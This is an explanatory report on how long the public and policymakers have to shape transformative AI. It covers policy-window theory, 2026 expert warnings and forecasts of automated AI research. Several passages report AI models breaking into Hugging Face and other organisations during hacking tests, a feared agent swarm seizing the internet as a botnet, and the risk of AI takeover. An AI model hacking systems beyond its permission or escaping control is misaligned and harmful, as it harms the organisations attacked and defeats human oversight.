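# How much time the public and policymakers have to shape transformative AI

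## What does it mean to say that the window for shaping AI is narrowing?

Transformative AI is AI that changes society about as much as the industrial revolution did. A few companies make most of the decisions about how to build the systems that might lead to it. Many observers think people outside those companies, such as legislators, regulators, voters and campaigners, can still influence how the change turns out but will soon lose the chance. Estimates of the time left range from a few months to several decades.

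That spread partly reflects disagreement about how fast AI will improve and how fast governments can move. It also arises because people use the metaphor of a closing window differently. They may mean that a powerful technology is about to arrive, that after some point nobody will be able to do anything about it, or that legislators who are interested this year will have lost interest by next year. These events can happen in different years and in any order.

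### What counts as transformative

The term "transformative AI" comes from Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation now called Coefficient Giving. Its *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016) defines transformative AI as future AI that would set off a change at least as significant as "the agricultural or industrial revolution". This definition is based on AI's effects, while two related terms are based on what a system can do, as the entry *Transformative AI* on the discussion site LessWrong points out. Artificial general intelligence is roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks, and superintelligence is AI that far surpasses the best humans at almost all intellectual work. A system could therefore be transformative while remaining worse than people at many things.

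It is less clear than it looks how large a change the comparison to the industrial revolution implies. Muehlhauser reported in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"* that most people who encountered the definition misunderstood it, perhaps because they had heard so much about a "4th industrial revolution", which sounds similar but means something else. Open Philanthropy's examples included AI that outperforms humans in a wide array of jobs and AI that makes major contributions to science. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) noted that it is far from obvious what it would take for advances like these to bring about change on the scale of the industrial revolution.

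Other writers define transformative AI differently, and the definition affects when it counts as having arrived. *Transformative AI and Scenario Planning for AI X-risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, collects several definitions. The research group Epoch counts AI that would cause such a change "if deployed widely". By that definition, transformative AI arrives when the system exists, even if hardly anyone uses it yet. By Open Philanthropy's definition, it arrives only once the transition is under way, which could be years later. Another definition in the post requires "practically irreversible change" across most important aspects of life. Because that definition includes a point of no return, anyone who adopts it will find it natural to say that it is too late to act once transformative AI is here, which Epoch's definition gives no reason to assume. Below, the term has Open Philanthropy's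 broad sense unless a writer defines it differently.

### Who can act, on what, and until when

A window is the period in which a specific group can still change a specific outcome without unacceptable sacrifices. Most statements about the window for shaping AI leave out some of these details. *The closing window for AI governance*, published in mid-2025 by the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, is typical. It warns that the window is "rapidly narrowing" because regulation takes years while the technology changes in months. The EU's AI Act took over three years to pass. But the outcomes it covers range from safety standards to the adaptation of whole societies, it calls on the public and private sectors at large to act, and it gives no date or event that would mark the window's end. The warning may well be right, but this vagueness makes it very hard to say what would show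 it to be wrong.

An invented example of a complete claim is that the US Congress can require companies to obtain a licence before training the largest models, until companies can train equally capable models on hardware that no regulator can track. A reader can check that claim, and changing any part of it changes the opportunity it describes. The European Parliament may have a smaller chance than Congress from the start, since, as the Centre for Future Generations notes, companies develop most frontier AI outside Europe. The chance to support displaced workers may last much longer than the chance to require licences, because a government that can still tax and spend can help people after they have lost their jobs. People who say it is too late and people who say there is plenty of time can therefore both be correct if they mean different institutions or policies.

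### Three dates that people run together

The capability date is the day an AI system can first do a specified task, such as carrying out an AI research project without human help. The point of no return is the moment after which a given action no longer works, whether or not anyone notices. A policy window is a short period when a legislature is ready to act on an issue.

Car pollution shows how far apart the capability date and the point of no return can be. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review* from the mid-2010s, recounts how the chemist Haagen-Smit discovered in the 1950s that car exhaust caused the smog in Los Angeles. By then cars had been in mass use for decades, and governments began to clean them up only after millions of dirty ones were on the road. Advocates of controls often lost at first, but their case grew stronger with time. As traffic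 grew, it became harder to deny that the harm called for rules, and as engineers improved the control devices, it became harder to claim that the rules were unworkable. Regulation came long after the capability date but still did much of what its supporters wanted, because the point of no return had not arrived. According to the article, this kind of success requires that the environment not collapse suddenly or change permanently while the law catches up.

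Early knowledge does not guarantee early action either. Scientists have known the basic mechanism of climate change for more than a century. According to the same article, climate change reached the policy agenda two to three decades after they had confirmed that it could matter in practice.

With AI, the point of no return could come well after the capability date, because a dangerous system might run for years while governments could still, in practice, shut down its data centres. It could also come before anyone had switched the system on, if so many investors, ministries and armed forces had staked their plans on it that no government would dare to stop it. Barnett has analysed such points of no return. A forecast of what AI will be able to do in 2028 is therefore evidence about how much time governments have, but estimating that time also requires an argument about what they could no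 longer do once AI had those capabilities.

### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, gave the best-known explanation of why control tends to come late. He described a dilemma in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. Society can control a technology while it is young, but nobody knows enough about its harmful consequences at that stage to justify doing so. By the time the consequences are apparent, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, 2018, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

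Many effects of a technology are hard to foresee early on because they depend on what people do with it, and they show only after firms have turned it into products and everyone else has adjusted to them. The technology is hard to change later because it becomes entrenched, as owners, workers and customers come to depend on it in its existing form and defend it. Collingridge also described other obstacles, which Genus and Stirling think later writers have neglected. Firms or states that compete with each other concentrate on getting ahead on one path and stop looking at alternatives. Experts with a stake in the technology shield it from criticism. Some technologies are also hard to correct because of their scale. In nuclear power, large irrigation schemes, the US space shuttle and other cases, he found long lead times, large units, heavy capital costs and a dependence on specialised infrastructure.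 The data centres where companies train AI systems share most of these features.

"Costly and slow" is weaker than "impossible", and the difference matters when discussing a deadline. Collingridge called what it takes to remedy a mistaken decision its control cost. If that cost rises gradually, no abrupt change marks the deadline, and the window closes when the cost exceeds what the people in charge will accept. Two observers can then agree on every technical fact and still disagree about the point of no return, because one would accept a deep recession to stop a dangerous system and the other would not. Collingridge recommended favouring decisions that are easy to reverse.

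People have controlled some technologies in time, which the dilemma, taken literally, would rule out. *Social Control of Technological Risks* treats knowledge and control as conditions that vary from case to case, so that strength in one can make up for weakness in the other. When biologists began to recombine DNA in the early 1970s, experts disagreed about whether a catastrophe was even possible. But the risk came from a small community of researchers who depended largely on public money, so a moratorium was feasible, and the work later resumed under tighter laboratory rules. The article concedes that this outcome may have been due to luck rather than good management.

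The same article puts AI in its most difficult group, weakly defined technologies. The term "AI" covers many activities with different risks, so a rule about "AI" is likely to restrict harmless uses and miss harmful ones, and developers can avoid it by making small changes. This is a fair worry about broad rules, but it applies less to a rule that covers only the training of the largest models, which takes place in a limited number of very big facilities. Even that training is harder to control than recombinant DNA was. The Centre for Future Generations observes that satellites can find a large data centre, but that outsiders cannot see whether the company inside it is training something harmless or something with military uses.

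### Why policy windows reopen

Whether a legislature is ready to act is a separate question from whether action would work. The standard account of legislative readiness comes from a 1984 book by the political scientist John Kingdon, who studied health and transport policy in the US federal government. As Signé (2026) summarises it in *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption*, three "streams" flow through a political system more or less independently: problems that people want government to solve, proposals that experts and officials have worked out, and politics, which covers elections, lobbying and the public mood. A policy window is the brief period in which the three come together.

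Cairney and Zahariadis (2016), in *Multiple streams analysis*, describe attention as lurching from one problem to another, while a workable proposal takes much longer to develop. It has to be technically feasible, affordable and consistent with the values of specialists in the subject, and elected politicians need a reason to want it. Attention often moves on before anyone can develop a proposal from scratch, so advocates prepare theirs in advance and wait for a problem to attach them to, though most windows close before anyone uses them.

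A shocking event does not always open a policy window. Signé cites Birkland's finding that the effect depends on whether the public already cares about the subject, how clear the causes of the event are, and whether organised groups are ready to use it. Later scholars have also split Kingdon's window into an agenda window, when an issue gets attention, and a decision window, when a proposal has to win enough votes across the parties and get past vetoes. On AI, Signé reports a 2024 study by Schiff, who found that public attention on social media leads attention in Congress only when people discuss the economic side of AI, and that discussion of its ethics had no such influence.

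Policy windows can be short. *How people make policy change happen*, from the American Friends Service Committee, a Quaker advocacy group, describes the window for US health reform after the 2008 elections as open "for a few weeks". That figure is loose, since Congress went on working on its plan during 2009. According to Commons Library's *Resources Assessing and Opening Policy Windows*, a collection for campaigners, a window may close because the crisis passes, a key official leaves, the problem seems to have gone away or no single proposal wins out.

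None of these things is permanent, since a new crisis can follow the old one and another official can take over. An essay from the Wilson Center, a research institute in Washington, gives the example of US interest in energy policy, which rose after the Arab oil embargo of 1973 and had faded by the time President Carter was trying to win support for his energy programme. It suddenly returned in the spring of 1979, when the loss of Iranian oil produced long queues at petrol stations. Some windows also open on a schedule. Hudson's *Policy Windows* quotes a distinction between episodic windows, which events such as natural disasters open, and recurrent ones, which come with elections and budgets. It also quotes a description of the image Kingdon had in mind, the launch window of a space flight, which a crew can miss and then have to wait for the planets to line up again.

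The image of a window assumes that the goal will remain achievable. A policy window closes because people stop paying attention or the politics change, and both can be reversed. After a point of no return, the means of acting are gone, so renewed attention achieves nothing. A legislature could be most willing to act when action no longer works. The Centre for Future Generations comes close to this worry when it suggests that serious international cooperation on AI may become feasible only after incidents grave enough to force leaders to act together. Whether that would be soon enough depends on how much irreversible damage such an incident, or its cause, had already done.

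### Working back from the point of no return

A simple relation ties these ideas together. It is this report's own formulation and comes from none of the works above.

Let T be the point of no return for a particular measure, and let L be its lead time, from the start of work to the day it takes effect. To be in time, the measure must take effect before T, so work on it must start before T − L. For example, if a law takes three years and work begins in October 2026, it takes effect in October 2029, which is too late if T comes earlier.

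Nobody knows T. The useful question is therefore how probable it is that T falls later than today plus L:

P(T > today + L)

Suppose, for illustration, that the point of no return has a 10% chance of arriving in any given year if it has not arrived already. A measure that takes one year then has a 90% chance of being in time. For a measure that takes three years, the chance is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%, and for a treaty that takes ten years, it is about 35%. The answer to "how long do we have?" therefore depends on what one wants to do with the time.

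The same calculation gives "narrowing" a more exact meaning. Delaying the three-year measure by a year lowers its chance, as seen from today, from 73% to about 66%. But if the year passes and T has not arrived, a measure started then has a 73% chance again, because the yearly risk has stayed the same. On these numbers, people could correctly say every year that there was still time but that it might soon run out, even though the window was not narrowing. The window narrows in the strict sense if the yearly risk rises. With risks of 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% in successive years, the three-year measure has about a 50% chance if work starts now, and about 34% if it starts a year from now and T has not yet arrived. The window also narrows if L grows, as Collingridge's account would suggest it will when more people come to depend on the technology.

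L can shrink too. It includes any wait for a policy window, but advocates can finish some of the work during that wait. If drafting and negotiation take two of the three years, a group that finishes them before the window opens needs only one more year. A group that starts drafting after an incident has caught the legislature's attention needs all three, and the attention may not last that long. For example, support for stricter US gun laws can jump by up to 20% after a mass shooting, but public interest generally fades within a month, according to Maricopa Community Colleges' *Policy Streams and “Windows” of Opportunity*.

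## Who says that it is not too late, and how much time do they give?

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers, during a test of their hacking skills. Days later its rival Anthropic reported that its own models had broken into three organisations, according to Nairametrics' *Anthropic researcher quits, warns AI labs are ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026). Nobody was hurt and the damage was small. Over the next four months, some researchers, executives and journalists said publicly that people could still bring AI under control but had little time left to do so.

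### The warnings of 2026

The UN's scientific panel on AI, a group of 40 experts who assess evidence for governments but cannot make rules, gave its warning before the incidents became public. According to The Next Web's *UN’s first global AI science panel warns the window to govern* (2026), the panel's preliminary report of 1 July found that effective global oversight could still be established, but perhaps not for much longer. The report described an "evidence dilemma", much like Collingridge's, in which the technology advances while policymakers wait for reliable data.

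Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic in early September. In his resignation thread, he wrote that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". According to the progressive news site Common Dreams, he then told CNN that the danger could rise sharply as soon as 2027 or 2028, when AI systems become able to do AI research themselves, and told Fox News that some in the field expected this within six months. He had been at Anthropic for only four months and left before any of his shares vested, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*, so he gave up money to say this. He said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, but he feared what the pressure to race would lead to.

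On 12 September VandeHei (2026), co-founder of the news company Axios, published *Behind the Curtain*, a column headlined "It's not too late". He warned that if the White House, Congress and the companies failed to act, the chances of the worst outcomes would "explode, likely early next year". He attributed this view to almost everyone he talks to privately "who truly understands AI". Readers cannot check who these people are, and the description would let him discount anyone who disagreed as not truly understanding AI. He also presented his proposals as the private views of lawmakers, officials and AI laboratories, some of whom would be subject to the rules he wants.

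The same day, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave two reasons for slowing down in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He said that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors, and that the agents that attacked Hugging Face had acted as a swarm that could have caused a catastrophe if it had been more capable. He worried that in 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He asked companies to give outside evaluators the same access as employees, democratic countries to agree on limits to the pace of progress, and the US and its allies to seek an understanding with authoritarian governments. He thought the risk would fall greatly if this gained "even an extra year or two" and researchers used the time well.

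The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* notes that Anthropic is preparing to sell shares to the public. A slowdown that applied to everyone would also tend to keep the present leaders ahead. These interests are a good reason to ask for outside evidence, though they don't make the co-founder's argument wrong.

Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI, briefed members of Congress behind closed doors on 16 September (Fourlis, *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, 2026). Asked how long lawmakers had to act, he told NBC News, "Maybe a year, but not much more than a year" (NDTV Profit, *'Godfather of AI’ Geoffrey Hinton Warns Congress To Act*, 2026). His reason was that AI had begun to design better AI.

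A week later, Miotti (2026), the head of the campaign group ControlAI, urged governments in Time magazine not to wait for another "warning shot". The time limit in his title, *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, is too vague for any date to contradict.

In November Hinton's message became more urgent. Freedom Bunker's *“That’s Terrifying”* (2026) quotes him as saying that he had been telling people AI might outsmart them within ten years, but that Paul Christiano now talked of the next 18 months. Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center, a safety research organisation, and joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation in September. In a lecture in Toronto on 9 November, he called the risk of an AI takeover within three years "high" and the risk in the next 6 to 12 months "meaningful". He also sits on the committee that has the final say on whether OpenAI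 releases a model, so he can act on his warning.

On 22 November, Alexandr Wang, who runs Meta's superintelligence laboratory, wrote that "how humanity acts over the next year will have great consequence" (quoted in TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence*). In the summer of 2025, his employer, Mark Zuckerberg, had described a much longer period, "the rest of this decade", as decisive in a letter reprinted in SVDaily's *Zuckerberg Promotes Superintelligence at Meta* (2025).

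Wang was reacting to a claim that a mathematician at Anthropic, working with the company's Claude model, had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, a problem more than 160 years old. Common Dreams called the claim unverified, while The Free Press Journal's *'Humanity Should Not Surrender Control To AI'* cites a report that independent mathematicians consider the proof almost certainly valid. Wang argued that AI research is far less demanding than such a proof, so models will soon automate it. This does not quite follow, because AI research depends heavily on know-how and experimentation, which he also listed among the things AI still lacks.

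| Speaker | Date in 2026 | Time given | What would end the chance | Who should act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UN scientific panel | 1 July | No figure reported | Technology outruns the making of common rules | Governments, together |
| Coxon | Early September | Until 2027 or 2028; six months according to some in the field | AI systems do AI research themselves | AI companies, perhaps through a temporary ban on improving models |
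| VandeHei | 12 September | Until about early 2027 | Leaders delay while AI starts to improve itself; the US loses its leverage over China | Congress, the White House, the companies, and the US with China |
| Amodei | 12 September | 6 to 12 months to a dangerous swarm; a year or two to be gained | Self-improvement outruns people's ability to understand and control AI | Companies, then democracies, then all major powers |
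| Hinton | 16 September | About a year | AI that designs better AI gets out of control | Congress |
| Miotti | 23 September | "While we still can" | Superintelligence | Governments, by prohibiting it |
| Christiano | 9 November | High risk within three years, some risk within 6 to 12 months | AI systems take over decisions from people | Laboratories and policymakers |
| Wang | 22 November | The next year | Unconstrained self-improvement | The AI industry |

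### Why the numbers cannot be averaged

Many of these figures are close to one year, but they measure different things. Hinton's year is the time he says Congress has left. Amodei's year or two is the time he hopes to gain, not an estimate of how much remains. Wang says that choices made in the next year will matter greatly, but does not say that choices made in 2028 will fail.

Even Hinton's answer could mean either that a law must be in force within a year or that Congress must start work on one by then. If the law takes 18 months from start to finish, Congress is already too late on the first reading, and on the second the point of no return is about two and a half years away. If he was still telling people that AI might outsmart them "within 10 years", his one-year deadline can't simply be the time until superintelligence arrives. It must be based on some earlier event, probably AI starting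 to improve itself, or on how slowly Congress works.

In September, Christiano put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 15% over three years, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Le « parrain » de l'intelligence artificielle met en garde contre un risque* (2026). Spread evenly, that is about 5% a year. If a takeover were the only thing that could make a law useless, a law that took three years would still have an 85% chance of being in time. The 15% risk is terrible, but the 85% chance is a strong reason to start on the law. In November he gave a higher figure, "something like a coin flip", but for a world where the laboratories build as fast as they can and nobody intervenes. He added that the risk would remain exceptionally high even with realistic policies.

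The speakers also expect different events to end the chance to shape AI. Coxon, Hinton and Wang expect it to end when AI systems take over the work of improving AI.

VandeHei thinks time is also limited for diplomacy, because the US leads China now and "may never have more leverage" to shape a joint framework. That chance could disappear while AI is still easy to control, if China catches up and loses interest in a deal. It could also last beyond the start of automated research, if both governments become alarmed at the same time. According to the UN panel, the two countries together hold about 90% of the computing power behind the world's leading AI supercomputers, which suggests why an agreement between them matters so much.

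Other people measured the remaining time by the congressional calendar. VandeHei wanted a special session in the autumn. More than 100 Democrats asked the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, to cancel the recess before the midterm elections so that members could draft AI safeguards, but he sent them home to campaign. According to Common Dreams, that made legislation unlikely before a new Congress met in January 2027. After Wang's post, Representative Yassamin Ansari said that "it can't wait until 2027". The missed session was a policy window in Kingdon's sense, and the next one is already scheduled. EU leaders heard Hinton in Dublin on 13 November and will discuss AI again on 5 February 2027, according to NTV's *Yapay zekanın babasından yeni uyarı* (2026). Such delays last months, and whether those months matter depends on which of the technical claims is right.

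Another problem with counting these statements as votes for "about a year" is that they are not independent. Hinton took his 18 months from Christiano. Coxon reported what others in the field think, and VandeHei reported what his contacts had told him, some of whom work at the AI companies. Amodei, Hinton and Christiano all point to the Hugging Face attack. Most of the statements in the table could come from a few hundred people in the same laboratories, looking at the same internal results. These people may know something that outsiders do not, but they are also likely to share any mistakes.

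### People who reject the claim

Some people think it is already too late, or at least that nobody with power will change course. Romero, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, wrote of Amodei's slowdown that "I guess it ain't happening". His reason was that President Trump had said no and China's leader, Xi Jinping, had dismissed the idea as a "Cold War playbook". Bremmer and Suleyman (2023) gave an older version of this view in *The AI power paradox*, writing that for at least the next few years a handful of private businesses would largely determine AI's path, "regardless of what policymakers in Brussels or Washington do".

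Events since September count somewhat against Romero's view. The White House has set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, and its accord with leading companies recommended steps similar to Amodei's outside evaluators. Neither is a slowdown, but they show that governments that had refused the large request granted smaller ones within weeks.

Amodei accepts part of the fatalists' case. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, he called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable" but argued that companies must slow down. He proposed, among other measures, a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a much more capable new model to improve its future ones.

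Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that favours an early pause, replied the next day that this was far too little. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, tested the proposal in his group's model of AI progress, generously assuming that the rule began in January 2027 and covered every small improvement. The median result was a delay of about two months in the full automation of AI research. The 14-day version that Anthropic has adopted as an experiment would delay it by about two weeks if the company kept to it throughout. Lifland stresses that these results are very uncertain. If they are even roughly right, Amodei's waiting period would provide only a small part of the year or two he wants, and the rest would have to come from stricter limits. Lifland thinks even a year or two would not be enough. He expects that making the risk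 very small would take many years of slowdown, which the US could not manage alone because its lead over China is much shorter.

Other people see no deadline. Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART" president, which implies that someone in charge can always step in later. Jensen Huang, the longtime head of Nvidia, which sells most of the chips used for advanced AI, said that Hinton's 10% estimate of the risk of human extinction was "not grounded on science". Huang has an obvious interest in continued growth, but he is right that nobody measured the risk. An estimate of 0% would have no better basis, though, and without a reliable estimate Huang cannot show that there is plenty of time.

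The physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein wrote in response to Wang that "there is no risk superintelligence is coming", Common Dreams reports, and that the danger comes from the "technofascists" who control the technology. If she is right, the warnings about self-improvement are unfounded, but people might still have limited time to stop governments and companies from using existing AI to entrench their power. Those who regard AI as a "normal technology" that will spread over decades make a more developed case, which has to be weighed alongside the forecasts.

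Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, agreed with the main point of Wang's post but objected that Wang did not say Meta would slow down or that the government should step in. Fithian wanted democratic governments to stop following the industry's lead. Wang had replied to criticism by pointing out that Meta had delayed its Muse model and that Zuckerberg had called for all laboratories to spend most of their computing power on customers instead of self-improvement, which would benefit Meta because it already has billions of users.

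### What became of earlier warnings

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a US non-profit, published an open letter asking AI laboratories for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. It asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not stop. There was no pause. The letter didn't give a date for a catastrophe or for when it would be too late to prevent one, so the absence of a catastrophe since then doesn't refute it.

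Amodei thinks that a pause made little sense in 2023 because researchers could not have used the time. In his view, the models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, so studying their dangers would have been like studying human psychology "by performing experiments on bacteria". This argument is persuasive about laboratory research but much less so about politics. Legislators did not need a dangerous model to experiment on before drafting a law, and a law that takes three years would be in force by now if they had begun it in 2023. Amodei now counts time for public deliberation among the benefits of slowing down.

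Bremmer, a political scientist, and Suleyman, who then led the AI company Inflection, made predictions that are easier to check. They claimed that companies would set AI's course for the next few years. This has held up fairly well, at least in the US, where VandeHei wrote three years later that there had been "no serious effort to control" AI. They also expected developers to succeed "soon" in building systems that could improve themselves, and developers say this began in 2026. Finally, they thought that models with more than 100 trillion parameters (adjustable numbers) would be viable within five years, by August 2028. Leading US companies no longer publish the size of their models, so outsiders may not be able to tell whether this prediction comes true.

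Their best-known warning is that if governments do not catch up soon, "it is possible they never will". It is also their least testable, because they did not say how soon or what catching up would involve, and because they claimed only a possibility, which could be true even if governments caught up late.

The AI Safety Clock has the same weakness, even though it gives a number. Michael Wade of the Swiss business school IMD launched it in September 2024 and explained it in TIME a month later. It stood at 29 minutes to midnight, midnight being the point when uncontrolled AI could threaten human existence. Wade called the reading "hard data" and based it on how sophisticated AI systems were, how independently they acted and how connected they were to physical systems. But he gave no rule for converting minutes into years, and he said machines might match human intelligence "in one year or ten".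 The break-ins of 2026 fit his concern about independence, but they cannot show whether 29 minutes was the right reading.

Some warnings from the same autumn did contain dates. According to another article in TIME, Senator Richard Blumenthal told a hearing in September 2024 that the latest prediction for artificial general intelligence was "one to three years", and William Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher, thought it might take as little as three years. Blumenthal's range runs from September 2025, which passed without general agreement that such a system existed, to September 2027. Three years was the shortest time Saunders thought possible, so a longer wait would not prove him wrong.

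When the date in a warning passes without the predicted event, how much this counts against the warning depends on how likely the speaker said the event was. Christiano, for example, put the chance of a takeover within three years at 15%. If someone gives equal credence to his figure and to a rival estimate of zero, three years without a takeover should lower their credence in his figure only from 50% to about 46%, because his figure also implied an 85% chance of no takeover. If he had said a takeover was nearly certain, the same three years should leave that person with almost no credence in his prediction.

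A claim that it will soon be too late to act is even harder to test, because people will find out whether they can still act only if they try. If Congress passes a strict law in 2028 and it brings the companies under control, Hinton's "not much more than a year" will have been wrong. If Congress passes nothing, September 2027 will pass without anyone knowing whether he was right. Amodei's worry about the botnet is easier to check than most. Between March and September 2027, evaluators could put the newest models on a closed copy of a large network and see how much of it the models can take over.

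## What do forecasts of AI progress say about the time available?

Forecasts published in 2026 put the decisive advance in AI anywhere from 2027 to the end of the century. The earliest dates come from a small group that models the automation of AI research, and the latest from large surveys of researchers. The dates differ partly because the forecasts are for different events, and partly because forecasters disagree about whether AI will speed up AI research.

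### The forecasts and how people made them

The AI Futures Project, whose model Lifland used to test Amodei's waiting period, became known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over coding and then AI research during 2027. The group's December 2025 model, described in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than its previous model did. In April 2026 the group's head, Daniel Kokotajlo, moved his median forecast for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028, meaning he thinks one is as likely as not to exist by then, according to the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). An automated coder is an AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

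In August the AI Futures Project published a simple version of its method. Let u be the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at an AI company. Without AI, u = 1, so u − 1 measures what AI adds. The model assumes that u − 1 doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo estimated that u was 2, that u − 1 doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to u = 20. On these estimates, u − 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. An automated coder would then arrive in the spring of 2028.

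The present speed-up is hard to measure. Kokotajlo's lower bound for u is 1.04, the low end of what METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, found in an experiment that it thought understated the effect. From that starting point, u − 1 must double almost nine times before the automated coder arrives, in the spring of 2030. Even a very large error about AI's present contribution therefore changes the date by only two years. The forecast depends mostly on the assumption that the doubling continues.

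The group also extrapolated from AI companies' revenue and from the length of tasks that AI can complete, and all three methods gave similar dates. This agreement is mildly reassuring, though the forecasters chose many inputs by judgement and acknowledged that they might have unconsciously favoured values that confirmed their views.

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) sharply shortened their forecasts on 10 November. They all forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027. That is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. In August, Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of the group, had given the superhuman researcher only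 a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. A METR report from inside Anthropic, published on 5 November, changed their minds most.

*Quickly, There's No Time*, a post by the widely read AI commentator Zvi, takes that report seriously but puts the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. In February, METR published a simpler, eight-parameter model based on the AI Futures one. METR says the model predicts that AI will do 99% of AI research and development in about 2032.

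The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a standing panel of AI scientists, economists, industry leaders, policy researchers and "superforecasters", people with unusually good forecasting records. Its survey of April and May 2026 used a demanding definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI). The system must be on sale and outperform the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful desk tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If that happened, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median was 2047.

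The largest survey comes from AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. It published its fourth round in September 2026, using answers collected in December 2024. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the group invited 19,874 people who had published in six leading venues in 2023. About 10% replied, leaving 1,580 usable responses. Respondents gave a 50% chance that by 2042 machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. That date was 2061 in the 2016 survey and 2047 in the 2023 survey.

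| Source | Forecast made | Event | Median or central date |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |
| AI Futures Project | April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 (Kokotajlo) |
| METR | February 2026 | AI does 99% of AI research and development | About 2032 |
| Portfolio, on AI Impacts | December 2024 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply | 2042 |
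| Forecasting Research Institute | April–May 2026 | AGI better than top professionals at nearly all desk work | 2050 (experts), 2047 (superforecasters), if before 2100 |

### Why the dates are so far apart

An automated coder has to master only one kind of work, while the Forecasting Research Institute's definition of AGI requires AI to master every desk job at a competitive price, and most of a panel to agree that it has. Someone could consistently expect the first in 2028 and the second in 2050, but only if they believed that AI that automates its own research would still need two decades to learn the rest. The AI Futures Project thinks the rest would follow quickly. The difference in definitions therefore explains the gap between the forecasts only for people who doubt that automated research would speed up AI progress that much.

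The forecasts also come with different conditions. The AI Futures Project now forecasts what will happen if AI develops as fast as is technically feasible and no government slows it down, so its dates cannot show that intervention would fail. The Forecasting Research Institute's median of 2050 leaves out the 20% chance that AGI does not arrive this century. Including that chance lowers the probability of AGI by 2050 to about 40% and moves the date at which it reaches 50% to the late 2050s. The same method gives about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, which matters more than the median to a government deciding whether to start on a law. These estimates are rough because they treat the panel's medians as one person's views.

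Forecasts can depend as much on a question's wording as on what the respondents know about AI. The AI Impacts survey also asked when machines could take over every occupation, and the answer was 2098, 56 years later than for every task. The gap is puzzling under AI Impacts' definitions, because an occupation consists of tasks and both questions are about what machines could do, not what employers would adopt. AI Impacts does not have a clear explanation. In a small online poll of 103 AI researchers in October, 22.3% said that AGI already existed, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. In that poll, AGI only had to match a well-trained person across a wide range of intellectual tasks. The poll is weak evidence about researchers in general, but it shows how much earlier the date can be under a lower standard.

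People inside the AI companies expect faster progress than people outside. Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) surveyed Anthropic's staff and US adults for *The AI expectations gap* and found that 91% of the staff and 39% of the adults expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. Over half of the staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their own current work by then, compared with 5% of US workers. The staff see unreleased models, but they have also chosen to work at a company built on the belief that AI will advance quickly, and much of their work is the kind of coding that AI does best. The AI Impacts survey probably has the opposite bias. Its organisers think it under-represents the leading companies, which have been publishing less in the venues it recruits from.

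Long forecasts have another weakness. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, describes a "moving horizon" in past predictions: people tend to put AGI 15 to 25 years away whenever they are asked. The finding comes from a limited set of predictions, but two of the medians fit it. The AI Impacts median of 2042 was 18 years away at the time of the survey, and the Forecasting Research Institute's median was 24 years away. The AI Impacts series as a whole does not fit, because its horizon was 45 years in 2016 and has shrunk a lot since.

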